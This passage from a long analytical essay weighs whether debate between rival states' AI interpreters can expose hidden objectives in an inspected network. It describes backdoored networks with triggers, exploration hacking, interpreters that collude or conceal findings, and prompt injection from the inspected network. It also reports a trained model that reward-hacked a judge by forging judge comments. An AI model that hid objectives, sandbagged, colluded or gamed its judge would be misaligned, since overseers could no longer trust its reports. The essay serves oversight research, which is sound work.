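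The proof also shows only that a good enough Bob exists. It describes how to construct him by gradually correcting his estimates, but each correction requires the true answers, which nobody has in a real dispute. Training might find a similar strategy, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The bound on Bob's effort contains the factor 2³𐞥, where q is the number of sub-claims Alice divides a claim into at each step. This factor is about a billion for ten sub-claims and about 10⁸⁹ for 99, so Alice would have to divide her claims into only a few pieces at a time.

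The paper first appeared as a preprint in 2025, and its definition of stability caused an error in the main theorem. The July 2026 revision corrects the definition. Two governments that intended to base an agreement on such a theorem would want their own mathematicians to check it.

With the sensitivity protocol, B would not need access to A's interpreter, because honest play is a dominant strategy (the best choice whatever the opponent does). This guarantee also holds for each question separately, including one carefully chosen by a hostile state. Li and colleagues' Bob also has an easier job, because he only has to understand how the sub-claims support the main claim. These are large improvements for an inspection, but they don't help with claims that are inherently sensitive.

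### Why claims of absence are the hard case

If B's interpreter loses the debate about F, State B can still allege that the network treats its users worse through some other mechanism, or that it has a different hidden objective. A's interpreter then has to defend the claim that no part of the network carries a hidden objective.

The papers on these protocols don't discuss inspections, but their measure of sensitivity is easy to apply. Suppose A's interpreter plays Alice and divides the network into 99 parts, with one sub-claim for each: "This part carries no hidden objective." If any one of these is false, the main claim is false. Each sub-claim is therefore enough to overturn it alone and needs a weight of 1, so ρ is 99. If the interpreter divides each part into 99 smaller ones, and each of those into 99 again, the cost is on the order of

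99³ = 970,299 runs

That is also the number of pieces in the network. Debate has saved the judges nothing compared with checking every piece.

| Claim | ρ | ρ³ |
|---|---|---|
| The effect appears in two thirds of 99 cases, so in a majority | about 4 | 64 |
| The effect appears in 50 of 99 cases, so in a majority | 50 | 125,000 |
| None of these 99 parts carries a hidden objective | 99 | 970,299 |
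| Part 57 carries a hidden objective | 1 | 1 |

Dividing the network differently doesn't help. If A's interpreter splits it in half each round, ρ is only 2, but it takes 20 rounds to reach a million pieces, and 2²⁰ is about a million.

The last row shows how much easier an accusation is to check. If B's interpreter names a part, then a smaller part inside it, and finally a single piece, A's interpreter has only one place to look, and the judges can settle the matter with one test, which a false accusation fails. But B's interpreter must first find the piece, and the protocol doesn't help it do that.

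B's interpreter might also have good reason to believe that a hidden objective exists without being able to find it. Barnes and colleagues describe an abstract version of this problem. One debater has a sound argument that some string of ones and zeros has a certain property, but can't produce the string. The other claims that no such string exists, and argues for this by repeatedly splitting the possibilities in half. The honest debater doesn't know which half contains the string, so it picks at random each time and almost certainly ends at a case where its opponent is right. In an inspection, B's interpreter might have found training documents that reward attacks on B's power grid, but not the trigger that makes the network carry one out. A's interpreter could go through the network piece by piece and say that each piece is clean. This would be an obfuscated argument, but it is such a natural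 one that A's interpreter could make it without intending to deceive anyone.

The figure of 970,299 also favors A, because it assumes that a network is clean if each of its pieces is clean. An objective might depend on two pieces that look harmless separately, and there are about 471 billion pairs.

### Whether a better protocol could help

Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do much better under their assumptions. If every division of a claim has a sensitivity of at least ρ, anyone who wants to be right with probability 1 − ε, whether the claim is true or false, has to ask at least

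(1 − 2ε) × ρᵈ

questions. To be right 90% of the time about the 970,299 pieces, the judges would need about 776,000 answers. The proof gives them every advantage. They can see the whole argument at once, they can choose each question in the light of earlier answers, and Bob is honest and on their side.

The main assumption is that human judgement is a black box, meaning the only way to learn what a judge would say about a piece is to ask. Earlier theories of debate assume this too. The proof also requires all the final questions to be different, and allows any answer to change while the rest stay the same. Li and colleagues suggest that better protocols will have to relax the black-box assumption, but doubt that the methods of the classic single-prover proof could be adapted to human judgement.

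In an inspection, however, both interpreters have the network's code and weights inside the facility. An interpreter may see that one part resembles a planted objective it met in training and go straight to it. The lower bound doesn't apply to an interpreter that can narrow the search this way, but it does apply to one that doesn't know where to look, or to judges who trust only their own answers. Even with the code, cryptographic theory allows for planted behaviour that no efficient examiner can detect.

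A mathematical proof about the weights would be another way to avoid the problem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that debates might eventually separate claims that depend on exact reasoning from those that depend on a lot of uncertain evidence. Debaters would have to prove claims of the first kind in a form that a computer can check, so a long argument would be safe as long as the computer checked every step. "No input activates this feature above 0.5" could be such a claim, although proving it for a large network might be very hard. Debaters could not prove "This network has no hidden objective" in this way until both states accepted a mathematical definition of a hidden objective.

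The states could also ask an easier question. A's interpreter might claim that at least two thirds of 99 search methods, each of which had found planted objectives in test networks, found nothing in A's network. This claim has a sensitivity of about 4, so the judges could check it with little work. But it could be true even if the network had an objective that most of the methods miss, and A could have chosen that objective to evade them.

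### Who wins if neither side can prove its case

Many debates about whether a model lacks a particular objective will probably end with B's interpreter unable to substantiate its accusation and A's interpreter unable to prove its denial, so the winner will depend on which side has the burden of proof.

If B has to show a violation, A wins when neither side can prove its case, so the more likely error is to clear a network that has a hidden objective. The judges have little to check, since they test only what B's interpreter shows them, but the rule rewards a state for building networks that are hard to search.

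If A has to show that its network is clean, B wins if the debate ends in a draw, and the more likely error is to condemn a clean network. B's interpreter could simply say that there was probably a flaw somewhere and leave A's interpreter to rule out a million places. Barnes and Christiano describe dishonest debaters using this tactic against honest arguments.

The published protocols differ on who wins a draw. In the physics debates of 2019, an argument stood unless the opponent could show a flaw, so a debater could win by dividing the possibilities into enough cases. The two later protocols reverse this, and the side that makes a sensitive claim loses. Two states that adopted either one would therefore decide who bears the burden of proof by choosing who plays Alice. A's interpreter, defending the claim of absence as Alice, would lose even if the network were clean. If B's interpreter played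 Alice and defended an accusation, it would have to say where the objective was.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 networks are in dispute and 50 of them have a hidden objective. The inspecting states' interpreters find 30 of these, and the owners of 285 of the 950 clean networks prove them clean. If inspecting states bear the burden of proof, 20 networks with hidden objectives pass and no clean network fails. If owners bear it, no network with a hidden objective passes, but 665 clean ones fail. Putting the burden on owners is better only if passing a network with a hidden objective is more than 33 times as bad as failing a clean one. A government might well think that it is for a model that controls weapons, but this would be hard to justify for a tool that checks programmers' code.

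Owners could try to meet the burden with their training records. If A has committed to its data and code, the search by halves can confirm that they produce the weights under inspection, and A can then argue that nothing in them would teach the network to treat users from B differently. But this is another claim of absence. If the network trained on ten billion documents, one bad document could make the claim false, so ρ is ten billion. The records do make the search easier, since people and interpreters can read documents much more easily than weights. They would also reveal much that A might want to keep secret, and clean records wouldn't rule out an aim the network had developed on its own.

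The states could instead split the burden of proof. B's interpreter would first have to point to something specific that needs explaining, such as the 22-point gap. A's interpreter would then lose unless it could explain it with an argument whose sensitivity is below an agreed limit. Both tasks are feasible, because an accusation about one measurement is easy to test and A no longer has to explain the whole network. A would still win if a hidden objective left no trace that B's interpreter could find.

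## Whether two untrusted interpreters produce the truth

A protocol can give the side with the right answer a winning strategy but can't make that side use the strategy. In the dispute over F, state B might find proof that A's network discriminates against its programmers and keep it secret. Or B's interpreter might find the proof and not tell B. The case for letting untrusted interpreters debate depends on such concealment being rare.

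### The argument from opposed interests

The states have agreed to ask whether the network gives worse security advice because it has detected a user from B. The answer is yes or no, so the correct answer favors one of the two states. In the simplest version of the argument, each state gains a point if it gets the verdict it wants and loses a point if it doesn't.

| The truth | The verdict | Payoff to A, the owner | Payoff to B, the inspecting state |
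|---|---|---|---|
| Network is clean | Clean | +1 | −1 |
| Network is clean | Hidden objective | −1 | +1 |
| Network has a hidden objective | Clean | +1 | −1 |
| Network has a hidden objective | Hidden objective | −1 | +1 |

Whatever the truth is, A wants the judges to find the network clean and B wants them to find that it isn't, so the correct verdict always benefits one of them. If that state can make its case, the judges will reach the right answer without having to trust either side.

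Each of these conditions may hold only some of the time. Let w be the chance that the side with the truth tries to win, a the chance that it wins if it tries, and b the chance that it wins anyway if it doesn't. Then

P(correct verdict) = w × a + (1 − w) × b

Suppose the network discriminates against users from B. If B's side tries to prove this 70% of the time, and wins 90% of those debates and 10% of the rest, the verdict is correct 66% of the time (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1). The other side's honesty isn't a separate term in this formula, but a skilful liar will reduce the 90% win rate.

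Protocols can raise a, but they do little to raise w. An owner with a clean network will nearly always want to show that it is clean. Most of the reasons for holding back apply to the inspecting state, so holding back is more likely to let a guilty network pass than to get a clean one condemned.

### Economic models of rival advocates

Economists have modelled contests like this since the 1980s, often with lawyers, lobbyists or competing firms in mind. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) considered parties who can withhold verifiable information but can't fake it. They found that competition between such parties isn't generally enough to bring out the truth if the decision-maker is unsophisticated or poorly informed. But if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, the decision-maker needs much less knowledge and sophistication, and sometimes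 none, which is encouraging for judges who know little about neural networks.

Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in *Competition in Persuasion*, summarise another result from the same paper, that all the information comes out if, whatever the truth is, some party wants it known. This is nearly a formal version of the argument from opposed interests.

Sophisticated judges might not need B. If they know that A has test results, they can assume the worst when A withholds them. An owner with mediocre results would then publish them to avoid looking worse, and only owners with the worst results would have nothing to gain by publishing. This reasoning fails if A might have no results. A may not know why its network behaves as it does, so the judges can't infer from its silence that it is hiding bad results.

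The theorem of Milgrom and Roberts rests on the strong assumption that information is verifiable. The sealed facility can make measurements of the network verifiable, but an interpreter can easily distort its written account of what they mean. The theorem is therefore a better guide to what happens to the measurements in an inspection than to the interpreters' readings of them. *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony* (Emons and Fluet, 2009) drops the assumption and lets parties misrepresent evidence at a cost.

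The judges could instead hire their own investigators. In *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, Shin (1998) compared an arbitrator who investigates alone with one who hears both parties. Hearing both parties was strictly better, even when the arbitrator was on average as well informed as they were. The advantage came from placing the burden of proof well, which lets the arbitrator learn something even when neither side wins outright.

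Some invented figures show how this can work. Suppose half of all suspicious gaps in the quality of advice have a hostile cause. If the cause is innocent, A can prove it 80% of the time, because it knows how it trained the network. If the cause is hostile, B can prove it 40% of the time. When neither side proves anything, the odds of a hostile cause are

P(B has no proof | hostile) / P(A has no proof | innocent) = 0.6 / 0.2 = 3

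The judges should therefore rule for B, even though B has proved nothing. With the burden of proof on A, their verdicts are right 90% of the time, compared with 70% if the burden is on B. If both states could prove their case 60% of the time, the judges would be right at most 80% of the time. So it can help for one side to know much more than the other, as long as the better-informed side has the burden of proof. This fits the explanation in Shin (1996), an earlier version of the paper, that improving one party's information brings increasing returns.

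This example depends on half of the gaps having a hostile cause. In the earlier example of 1,000 disputed networks, neither side could prove its case for 685 of them, and only 20 of those had a hidden objective. A judge who wanted the most likely answer for each network would clear all 685. The burden of proof should fall on the owner only when the accusation is specific enough that an innocent owner could usually answer it.

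Evidence about a network also takes effort to find. Dewatripont and Tirole's *Advocates* (1999) studies an employer who can't see how hard its investigators work and can pay them based only on the final decision. In Gentzkow and Kamenica's summary, two advocates with opposed interests either find more evidence than one unbiased investigator or cost the employer less. An investigator who has found evidence for one side may have little reason to look for evidence that would cancel it, but an opposing advocate has a strong reason to look.

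Kartik, Lee and Suen (2017), in *Investment in concealable information by biased experts*, note that this model lets the decision-maker commit to payments that depend on the outcome. The judges in an inspection would pay nobody, but each state would probably reward its own engineers for winning, which may have a similar effect.

Competition can also reduce how much information the two sides reveal. In an example from Gentzkow and Kamenica, two firms each sell a drug that has a 20% chance of being highly effective for any given customer. Half of the customers always buy the drug that looks better. The other half buy it only if its chance of being highly effective is above 50%. Each firm can reveal how well its own drug works or reveal nothing.

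If both firms reveal, each sells to 34% of customers, and if neither does, each sells to 25%. But a firm that reveals alone sells to only 20%, while its silent rival sells to 40%. So both stay silent, although they would each sell more if both revealed. If each firm could also test the other's drug, each would expose its rival and the customers could learn everything.

Gentzkow and Kamenica prove a general version of this. Competition can never produce less information than collusion, whatever the parties want, if and only if each party can produce alone any more informative result that all of them could produce together. Equal access to A's network, with the same tools and computing time, comes fairly close to meeting this condition. The condition fails for A's training records, because only A can produce them.

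The proof also assumes that experiments are free, that everyone sees the results and that no party starts out knowing more than another. It rules out burying good evidence in useless messages, which is roughly how an obfuscated argument works.

### An inspecting state that keeps its evidence

B may be able to prove its case and choose not to. The proof might show A which interpretability methods B has, and A could train its next network to defeat them. B may also want to keep the flaw to exploit it. Suppose a certain phrase activates F for any user. B's intelligence service could hide the phrase in widely used code, and the network would then miss security weaknesses when programmers in A used it to check that code.

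Let V be what B gains by winning rather than losing, m the cost of exposing its methods and x the value of the flaw. If B would lose without its proof, it will reveal the proof only if

a × V > m + x

If V is 10, a is 0.9 and m is 3, B stays silent whenever the flaw is worth more than 6. B is more likely to stay silent about a more dangerous flaw.

*Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) shows that an opponent can make this problem worse. In the paper's model, each party may hold evidence, which it can reveal or hide but can't fake. In a simple case with B alone, the judges start out 50% sure of a violation. B has evidence half the time, and this evidence could leave the judges anywhere from 0% to 100% sure, with every level equally likely. The table gives the weakest evidence that B would reveal, with costs measured in percentage points of the judges' belief.

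| Cost to B | B reveals evidence that would leave the judges at least this sure |
|---|---|
| Revealing costs 10 points | 52% |
| Neither costs anything | 41% |
| Hiding costs 10 points | 32% |

When A can also reveal evidence, B expects A's disclosures to move the judges towards B's view of the truth, on average, because B believes its own evidence. Suppose revealing evidence has a downside for B. If B is undecided about whether to speak, it thinks the judges underestimate the chance of a violation, but it can leave A to correct them and avoid the downside. In the extreme case where A's evidence would settle the question, B would never accept the downside of revealing anything.

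Kartik and colleagues conclude that adding a second party can leave the decision-maker worse off, even if the two parties want opposite verdicts. They say this qualifies Shin's case for adversarial procedures. When the parties lose something by hiding evidence, the effect reverses and each party reveals more because the other does.

States could therefore agree to penalise concealment. Kartik and colleagues mention that US road safety regulators fined Honda $70 million in 2015 for not reporting hundreds of death and injury claims. In an inspection, a shared log of every experiment would make it hard for B to hide a result it obtained inside the facility. But the proof might be a pattern in ten million logged results that only B's interpreter can recognise, and nobody could punish B for not reporting it.

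Penalties for concealment would also invite accusations of concealment. Fluet and Lanzi, in *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, model a cross-examiner who tries to persuade a court that the other side withheld something relevant. They find that such cross-examination makes the court's decisions worse without appropriate safeguards. An accuser in an inspection should at least have to say which experiment is missing from the log.

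A simpler remedy would be to split the burden of proof, so that B only has to show the 22-point gap and doesn't have to reveal how its interpreter traced the gap to F. The gap comes from ordinary messages and replies, which expose little about B's methods. This doesn't help if B wants to keep the flaw for its own use, since B would then not raise the matter.

A false "clean" verdict that B has chosen is arguably B's own affair if nobody else relies on it. But other countries might rely on it, especially if they buy the network or belong to the same treaty. They would need the right to bring their own interpreter.

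### States that both prefer an unclear result

In the payoff table, whatever one state gains the other loses, so the two have no reason to cooperate. But in practice, a clear verdict might hurt both. A guilty verdict could oblige B to impose sanctions that damage its own economy, and either verdict sets a precedent for inspecting B's networks later.

Suppose any clear verdict costs each state k, in addition to the payoffs in the table, and an unclear result gives both states zero. If both think that B would win with probability q, then

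B prefers an unclear result if 2q − 1 < k

A prefers an unclear result if 1 − 2q < k

If k is 0.3, both prefer an unclear result whenever B's chance of winning is between 35% and 65%. They would then avoid a verdict in the disputes where outsiders would learn the most from one. Strong evidence tends to make one side prefer a verdict. If B has a 95% chance of winning, k would have to be above 0.9 for B to prefer an unclear result.

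The states could keep the result unclear by agreeing on a vague question or spending all the rounds on cruxes that hardly matter. Gentzkow and Kamenica also point out that parties who speak in turn may stay quiet because each expects its disclosure to provoke a more damaging one. Simultaneous filing removes some of this fear, and a rule for who wins when neither side proves its case would prevent an unclear result. Two governments could still agree to drop the dispute, and the judges could not stop them.

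Both states might also withhold evidence even when they want the truth known. Gentzkow and Kamenica describe parties who all want the public to know two facts but would rather it knew neither than only one. If each party can reveal just one fact, they may all stay silent. A's training records could look incriminating without B's experiments to put them in context, and B's experiments alone could expose B's methods without settling anything. The facility could avoid this by holding both sets of evidence and opening them together.

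### An interpreter that does not serve its own state

Even if a government wants to win the debate, its interpreter may not try to win. Critics raised this objection to debate on weights, where deceptive debaters have no incentive to expose each other. Training the interpreter on a definition of deception might not help, because it could learn to report whatever fits the definition and miss any deception that doesn't.

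One reply is that oversight only has to work on systems capable enough to help researchers develop better methods, so it doesn't have to catch every deceptive system. This may satisfy a company that plans to improve its methods with each new model, but it is less reassuring to a state that has to get a single verdict right.

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what a developer would have to show before relying on a system trained through debate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. The developer must defend four claims:

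- Training has taught the system to play the debate game well.
- Playing the game well means giving correct answers nearly all the time.
- The system remains about as accurate after training.
- The company can tolerate the few errors that are left.

The sketch also assumes that human judgements are reliable enough and that the protocol defeats obfuscated arguments. Its remaining assumption, that the system will try high-reward strategies during training, matters most for an interpreter's loyalty. Training can only reward behaviour that a system tries. In exploration hacking, a system deliberately avoids strategies that would earn a high reward, so that training never reinforces them. An interpreter that didn't want humans to learn about a certain kind of feature could avoid mentioning it in practice debates, and its trainers would see a good debater whose results had stopped improving.

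Buhl and colleagues want an exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that the system isn't passing up much reward. They suggest freezing one debater and training its opponent further. If the frozen debater's reward doesn't fall much, it probably wasn't holding back. B could run this test at home with two copies of its own interpreter. They also suggest estimating how much a trusted model could gain by making many attempts and keeping the best, then checking that the system being trained does at least as well.

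Buhl and colleagues don't know how to obtain a robust guarantee and call this a major gap in their argument. They also expect a solution to require new ways of looking inside models, in which case B would need a trustworthy interpreter to check its interpreter.

Another reason the safety case fits a single inspection poorly is that it is meant to show a low error rate in a setting where a few errors can't do much damage and the company keeps retraining the system as it works. In an inspection, one error could clear a dangerous network, and retraining the interpreter afterwards wouldn't reverse the verdict.

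For especially important outputs, Buhl and colleagues suggest running a debate several times and accepting an answer only if it wins every time. This guards against random mistakes, but an interpreter trying to hide something could hide it every time.

B could instead use several interpreters from different developers. If three interpreters would each overlook or conceal a hidden objective 20% of the time, independently of one another, all three would do so less than 1% of the time. The true figure could be much closer to 20% if they learned from the same data or from one another's outputs. B would also want human engineers who could follow up leads that its interpreters had dropped.

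### A shared interest in a false verdict

If A's network has a hidden objective, A's interpreter is already arguing that it has none, so the judges will wrongly find the network clean if B's interpreter holds back. B's interpreter can do this without communicating with A's. It might do so because it has a similar objective, or because it has concluded that AI systems fare better when human inspectors find nothing. To get a clean network condemned, A's interpreter would have to lose on purpose, and A's engineers would have strong reason to investigate the loss.

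Collusion between debaters should be unstable during training, because a debater that leaves a flaw unmentioned gives up the reward for pointing it out. An exploration guarantee would therefore also be evidence against collusion. During the inspection itself, however, B's interpreter may gain nothing by winning unless training has given it the goal of winning.

Two rival states are better placed than a single developer to avoid collusion between debaters. The debaters in Hubinger's design are copies of one model and would have the same reasons to collude. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also ran on models from one company. Interpreters that rival states built separately would have less in common, although they might still have learned from much of the same public text.

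The inspected network could also influence an interpreter directly, because an interpreter has to read the network's outputs and language models sometimes treat text they read as instructions. A could train its network to output instructions to report nothing unusual, and a network with a hidden objective might learn to do so by itself. B could run several copies of its interpreter on different parts of the evidence, show some of them only numbers, and compare their conclusions. Short statements in a fixed format would also leave the debaters less room to signal to each other.

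A third country could test for collusion by mixing networks with planted objectives into the inspections. An interpreter that conceals 30% of the objectives it finds would have about a 3% chance of reporting all ten planted ones, since 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.03. This works only if the interpreter cannot tell planted objectives from real ones, because otherwise it could report the planted ones and hide the rest.

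### When one interpreter is stronger

B's interpreter could be loyal and still lose because it is worse at its job. Elo ratings, which come from chess, give a rough idea of how much ability matters in a contest. They predict that a player who is d points weaker will score

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

of the available points, which is 36% for a gap of 100 points and 9% for a gap of 400.

In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) applied similar ratings to AI systems that oversee stronger ones. They estimated how often oversight would succeed in a chain where each model, once trusted, oversees a stronger one. With a gap of 400 points in general ability, oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in a debate game, 13.5% in Mafia (a party game of hidden roles), 10.0% in a game about backdoors in code, and 9.4% in a war game. All four success rates fell further as the gap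 grew.

The weaker side succeeded far more often in debate than in the other games, but its success rate of 51.7% is still little better than a coin toss. None of the games involved examining a network's weights, so the figures are weak evidence of how often an interpreter would win. The backdoor result is still a warning, because looking for a planted flaw in code resembles looking for a hidden objective more than debating a general question does.

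Public comparisons of leading American and Chinese models can't replace such a test. They mostly measure general abilities such as coding, mathematics and answering questions, and a model could do well on all of these without being good at interpreting another network. The comparisons also omit any interpreter that a government has kept secret, and they don't account for how much computing power each government would give its interpreter during an inspection.

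Even if the two interpreters are equally capable, the owner, A, has a further advantage because it knows what data it used, which problems it noticed during training and how it tried to fix them. Its interpreter may have practised on earlier versions of the network for months, while B's interpreter first sees the network in the facility. If A put a hidden objective in the network, it also knows which parts its interpreter should avoid examining.

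Unequal computing power can distort even honest measurements. *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) models adversarial judges, who compare the most favourable piece of evidence from each party, and neutral investigators, who average a sample. It finds that neither system is always better.

Suppose that F has no effect on the advice, and each interpreter repeats the 1,600-message test on fresh messages and files only the result that best supports its side. The measured gap has a standard error of about 3 points. If both run the test 100 times, their filed results should be about equally far from zero, and a judge who takes the midpoint will be right on average. If B runs it 1,000 times and A only 10 times, B's best result will be about 3.2 standard errors above zero and A's about 1.5 below. The midpoint will then be about 2.5 points above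 zero, even though the true gap is zero.

With a shared log, the judges could average all 1,010 tests, which would remove the bias. The log wouldn't make up for an interpreter's not knowing which test to run. The states could address that by putting all their tools into the common set, but each would then be giving its rival methods it may have wanted to keep to itself. They could also give the weaker interpreter more time. The theory of doubly-efficient debate offers some hope that this would work, because it allows the honest side to be much weaker.

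The states would have to find out by experiment how much extra time is fair. They could hold practice debates about some networks in which a third country had planted objectives and some in which it hadn't. Suppose A's interpreter wins 95% of the debates in which it is right, but B's wins only 60%. The states could give B's interpreter more time until it also won an acceptable share of the debates in which it was right, provided that A's share didn't fall too far. Equal numbers of wins would be the wrong target, since B's interpreter could reach it by winning more debates in which it was wrong.

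A would probably resist a handicap that made its network easier to condemn. It could also train its interpreter to lose some practice debates so that B received less extra time. The third country could reduce the incentive to do this by basing B's extra time on B's results against several opponents, including A's interpreter.

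## How well human judges decide debates

Even when a debate is fair and the interpreters are equally matched, a person must answer a small question at the end, and the guarantees of every debate protocol depend on that person usually answering correctly. Researchers have tested judges on debates about short stories, COVID-19, scientific discoveries, computer code and mathematics. No published experiment appears to have tested them on a debate about the inside of a neural network, so applying the results to an inspection involves some guesswork.

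### Judges who cannot see the evidence

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, 2023) reported the first experiment in which debate helped people with a realistic task. They recruited 19 people at New York University, most of them from its debating team, to argue about science-fiction stories. The debaters had read the story, but the judge saw only the question, two possible answers, the debaters' arguments and short quotations that the software marked as genuine. They compared debate with consultancy, in which one expert argued for a single answer that was wrong half the time. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter.

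In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had overlooked an important argument or piece of evidence, which a better debater might have found. In 52% of the consultancies they got wrong, the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence, and a better consultant would presumably do this more often. In a third of the mistaken debates, the judge had stopped too soon, either after one round or immediately after switching sides, so the debaters could not answer the judge's final reasoning. In an inspection, the judges could share a draft of their reasoning and allow each interpreter one more reply.

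When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate did no better than consultancy. Khan and colleagues had more success in 2024 with stronger models. Their judges became more accurate as the debaters became better at winning, as one of the New York researchers explains in a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*. Consultancy showed the opposite trend, but the AI judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time, which made consultancy look worse than it was. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) repeated the comparison with a judge that was harder to fool. Training the debaters to win raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, and training the consultants made no difference.

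In all these experiments, the debaters had a text that the judge could not see. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues removed this advantage and found that debate was little better than letting the judge answer alone. It reduced accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model as them. Much of the early benefit of debate therefore seems to have come from showing the judge the right passage.

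The judges in an inspection can't read the network's weights, so they would also need this kind of help. Measurements from the sealed facility would take the place of the genuine quotations, but they would be harder to understand than a sentence from a story, which anyone who reads English can follow. A judge who sees that F was active on 88% of some set of messages still needs someone to explain why that matters.

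### Judges who start with the wrong belief

Judges in a dispute between rival states would probably have an opinion before the debate began. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* studied 68 people, half of whom accepted the mainstream scientific view of COVID-19 and half of whom were sceptical of it. They judged whether claims about the disease were true, before and after hearing from AI debaters or a consultant. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. With consultancy, it went from 61.4% to 60.0%.

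Mainstream judges accounted for most of the difference. When they began with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, they changed their minds about 60% of the time. Overall, mainstream judges went from right to wrong in 22.9% of consultancies and 8.6% of debates. Among sceptics, debate's advantage over consultancy was 4.7 points, which could easily be due to chance.

The judges were also too sure of themselves. Their Brier score (lower is better) was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Always claiming to be 50% sure scores 0.25, so their stated confidence was barely more useful than a constant 50% guess after debate, and less useful after consultancy.

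*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* is the largest recent study, with 507 judges in five conditions. The topics were scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and the 3D printing of organs. The researchers first asked each judge about the general topic (for example, whether supersonic aircraft exist) and then about a specific point (what American policy on them was in the 1970s). The judge then read three rounds of argument between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and answered the specific question again. In the consultancy condition, the judge questioned a single copy instead.

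| Condition | Number | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 judges | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 92 judges | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, general belief right | 47 of the 92 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| Debate, general belief wrong | 45 of the 92 | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Majority vote after debate | 72 groups of three | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 72 groups of three | 45.8% | 65.3% |

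The improvement from debate is statistically significant, but it comes from only 92 of the 507 judges. The number with the right answer rose from 38 to 53. With so few judges, the standard error of the final figure is about 5 points, so 57.6% isn't clearly better than chance or the 48.8% for consultancy. The experiment is better evidence that debate makes judges more accurate than that they usually reach the right answer after a debate.

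The judges with the wrong general belief are the most worrying for an inspection. Debate more than doubled their accuracy, but most of them still gave the wrong answer. An analyst from State B who has spent a career assuming State A's technology is hostile may be in a similar position if State A's network is clean.

Consultancy raised the judges' average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100 without making them more accurate. If B's judges heard only A's interpreter explain its own network, they might become more confident in their verdict without being better informed.

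### When a second debater helps

Debate can still help when the judge sees everything. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested five pairs of AI models. In each pair, the weaker model saw the full programming or logic problem and judged the stronger model's solution. Adding a critic that could agree or disagree with the solution made no difference in two pairs, but raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in the other three, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions.

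In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked much less after receiving a critique. The two conditions always occurred together, and five pairs are too few to show which one matters.

An interpreter would almost certainly know more about a network than the judges. Whether the judges would check its claims depends partly on the procedure, which requires them to order the test themselves when the crux is a measurement. But if the crux is whether setting a feature to zero is a fair way to switch it off, there may be nothing to measure, and the judges may defer to whichever interpreter sounds more expert.

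Judges may benefit more from hearing two independent cases than from hearing the debaters answer each other. When the researchers removed the rebuttals from the programming and logic debates, the judges did about as well. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reports a similar result with two consultants who argued opposite sides without seeing each other's arguments. The judge was right 77% of the time, close to the figure for debate. An inspection would still need several rounds to narrow the dispute, which was not part of these experiments.

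The evidence is mixed on whether two governments could avoid human weaknesses by appointing an AI judge. In the COVID-19 study, AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time, more often than the human judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. *Jagged Judges* (2026) found that AI judges often reverse their verdicts when someone challenges them. The two states would also have to agree on whose model to use as the judge, a problem they already have with interpreters.

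### Debaters that learn to exploit the judge

In most of these experiments, the debaters had no training against the judge they faced. A state that wanted to win would train its interpreter on judges as similar as possible to the real ones, and the interpreter might learn to exploit their weaknesses.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, researchers at Google DeepMind trained a model, Alice, to solve mathematics problems and rewarded it whenever a weaker model acting as judge accepted its answer. Alice learned to add comments written to look as if they came from the judge, and by 60% of the way through training it did so almost every time. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and its verdicts depended less and less on whether the answers were correct.

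The researchers then trained a critic, Bob, alongside Alice, and the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Alice's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without Bob and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. Alice also stayed near its best as training went on, whereas without Bob its accuracy declined. This matters when nobody has the right answers, because the trainers then can't tell when to stop training.

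But debate only worked after the researchers limited Bob's criticisms to 150 words. Without a limit, Bob wrote more and more and won almost every debate, because the judge was biased towards long arguments. The researchers think debaters will exploit the judge unless something restrains them.

Bob behaved worse with a weaker judge. It invented quotations from Alice's solution and accused Alice of misreading the question, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting Alice reply made the judge's verdicts more reliable, although Alice's replies were full of capital letters and accusations. Rebuttals may therefore be more useful when the judge can't check a claim alone, as would usually be the case in an inspection.

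Wells and colleagues had less success in a similar experiment in 2026. Their model's solutions became more accurate, but its critic learned to win with spurious objections, and this exploitation grew worse during training. The DeepMind researchers note that the model could already solve most of the problems at the start, and they suspect this is why Wells and colleagues had to handicap it by restricting its private reasoning. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) argues that the weakness is structural and that a model's verdict on an answer it is shown does not track correctness in the way such training assumes.

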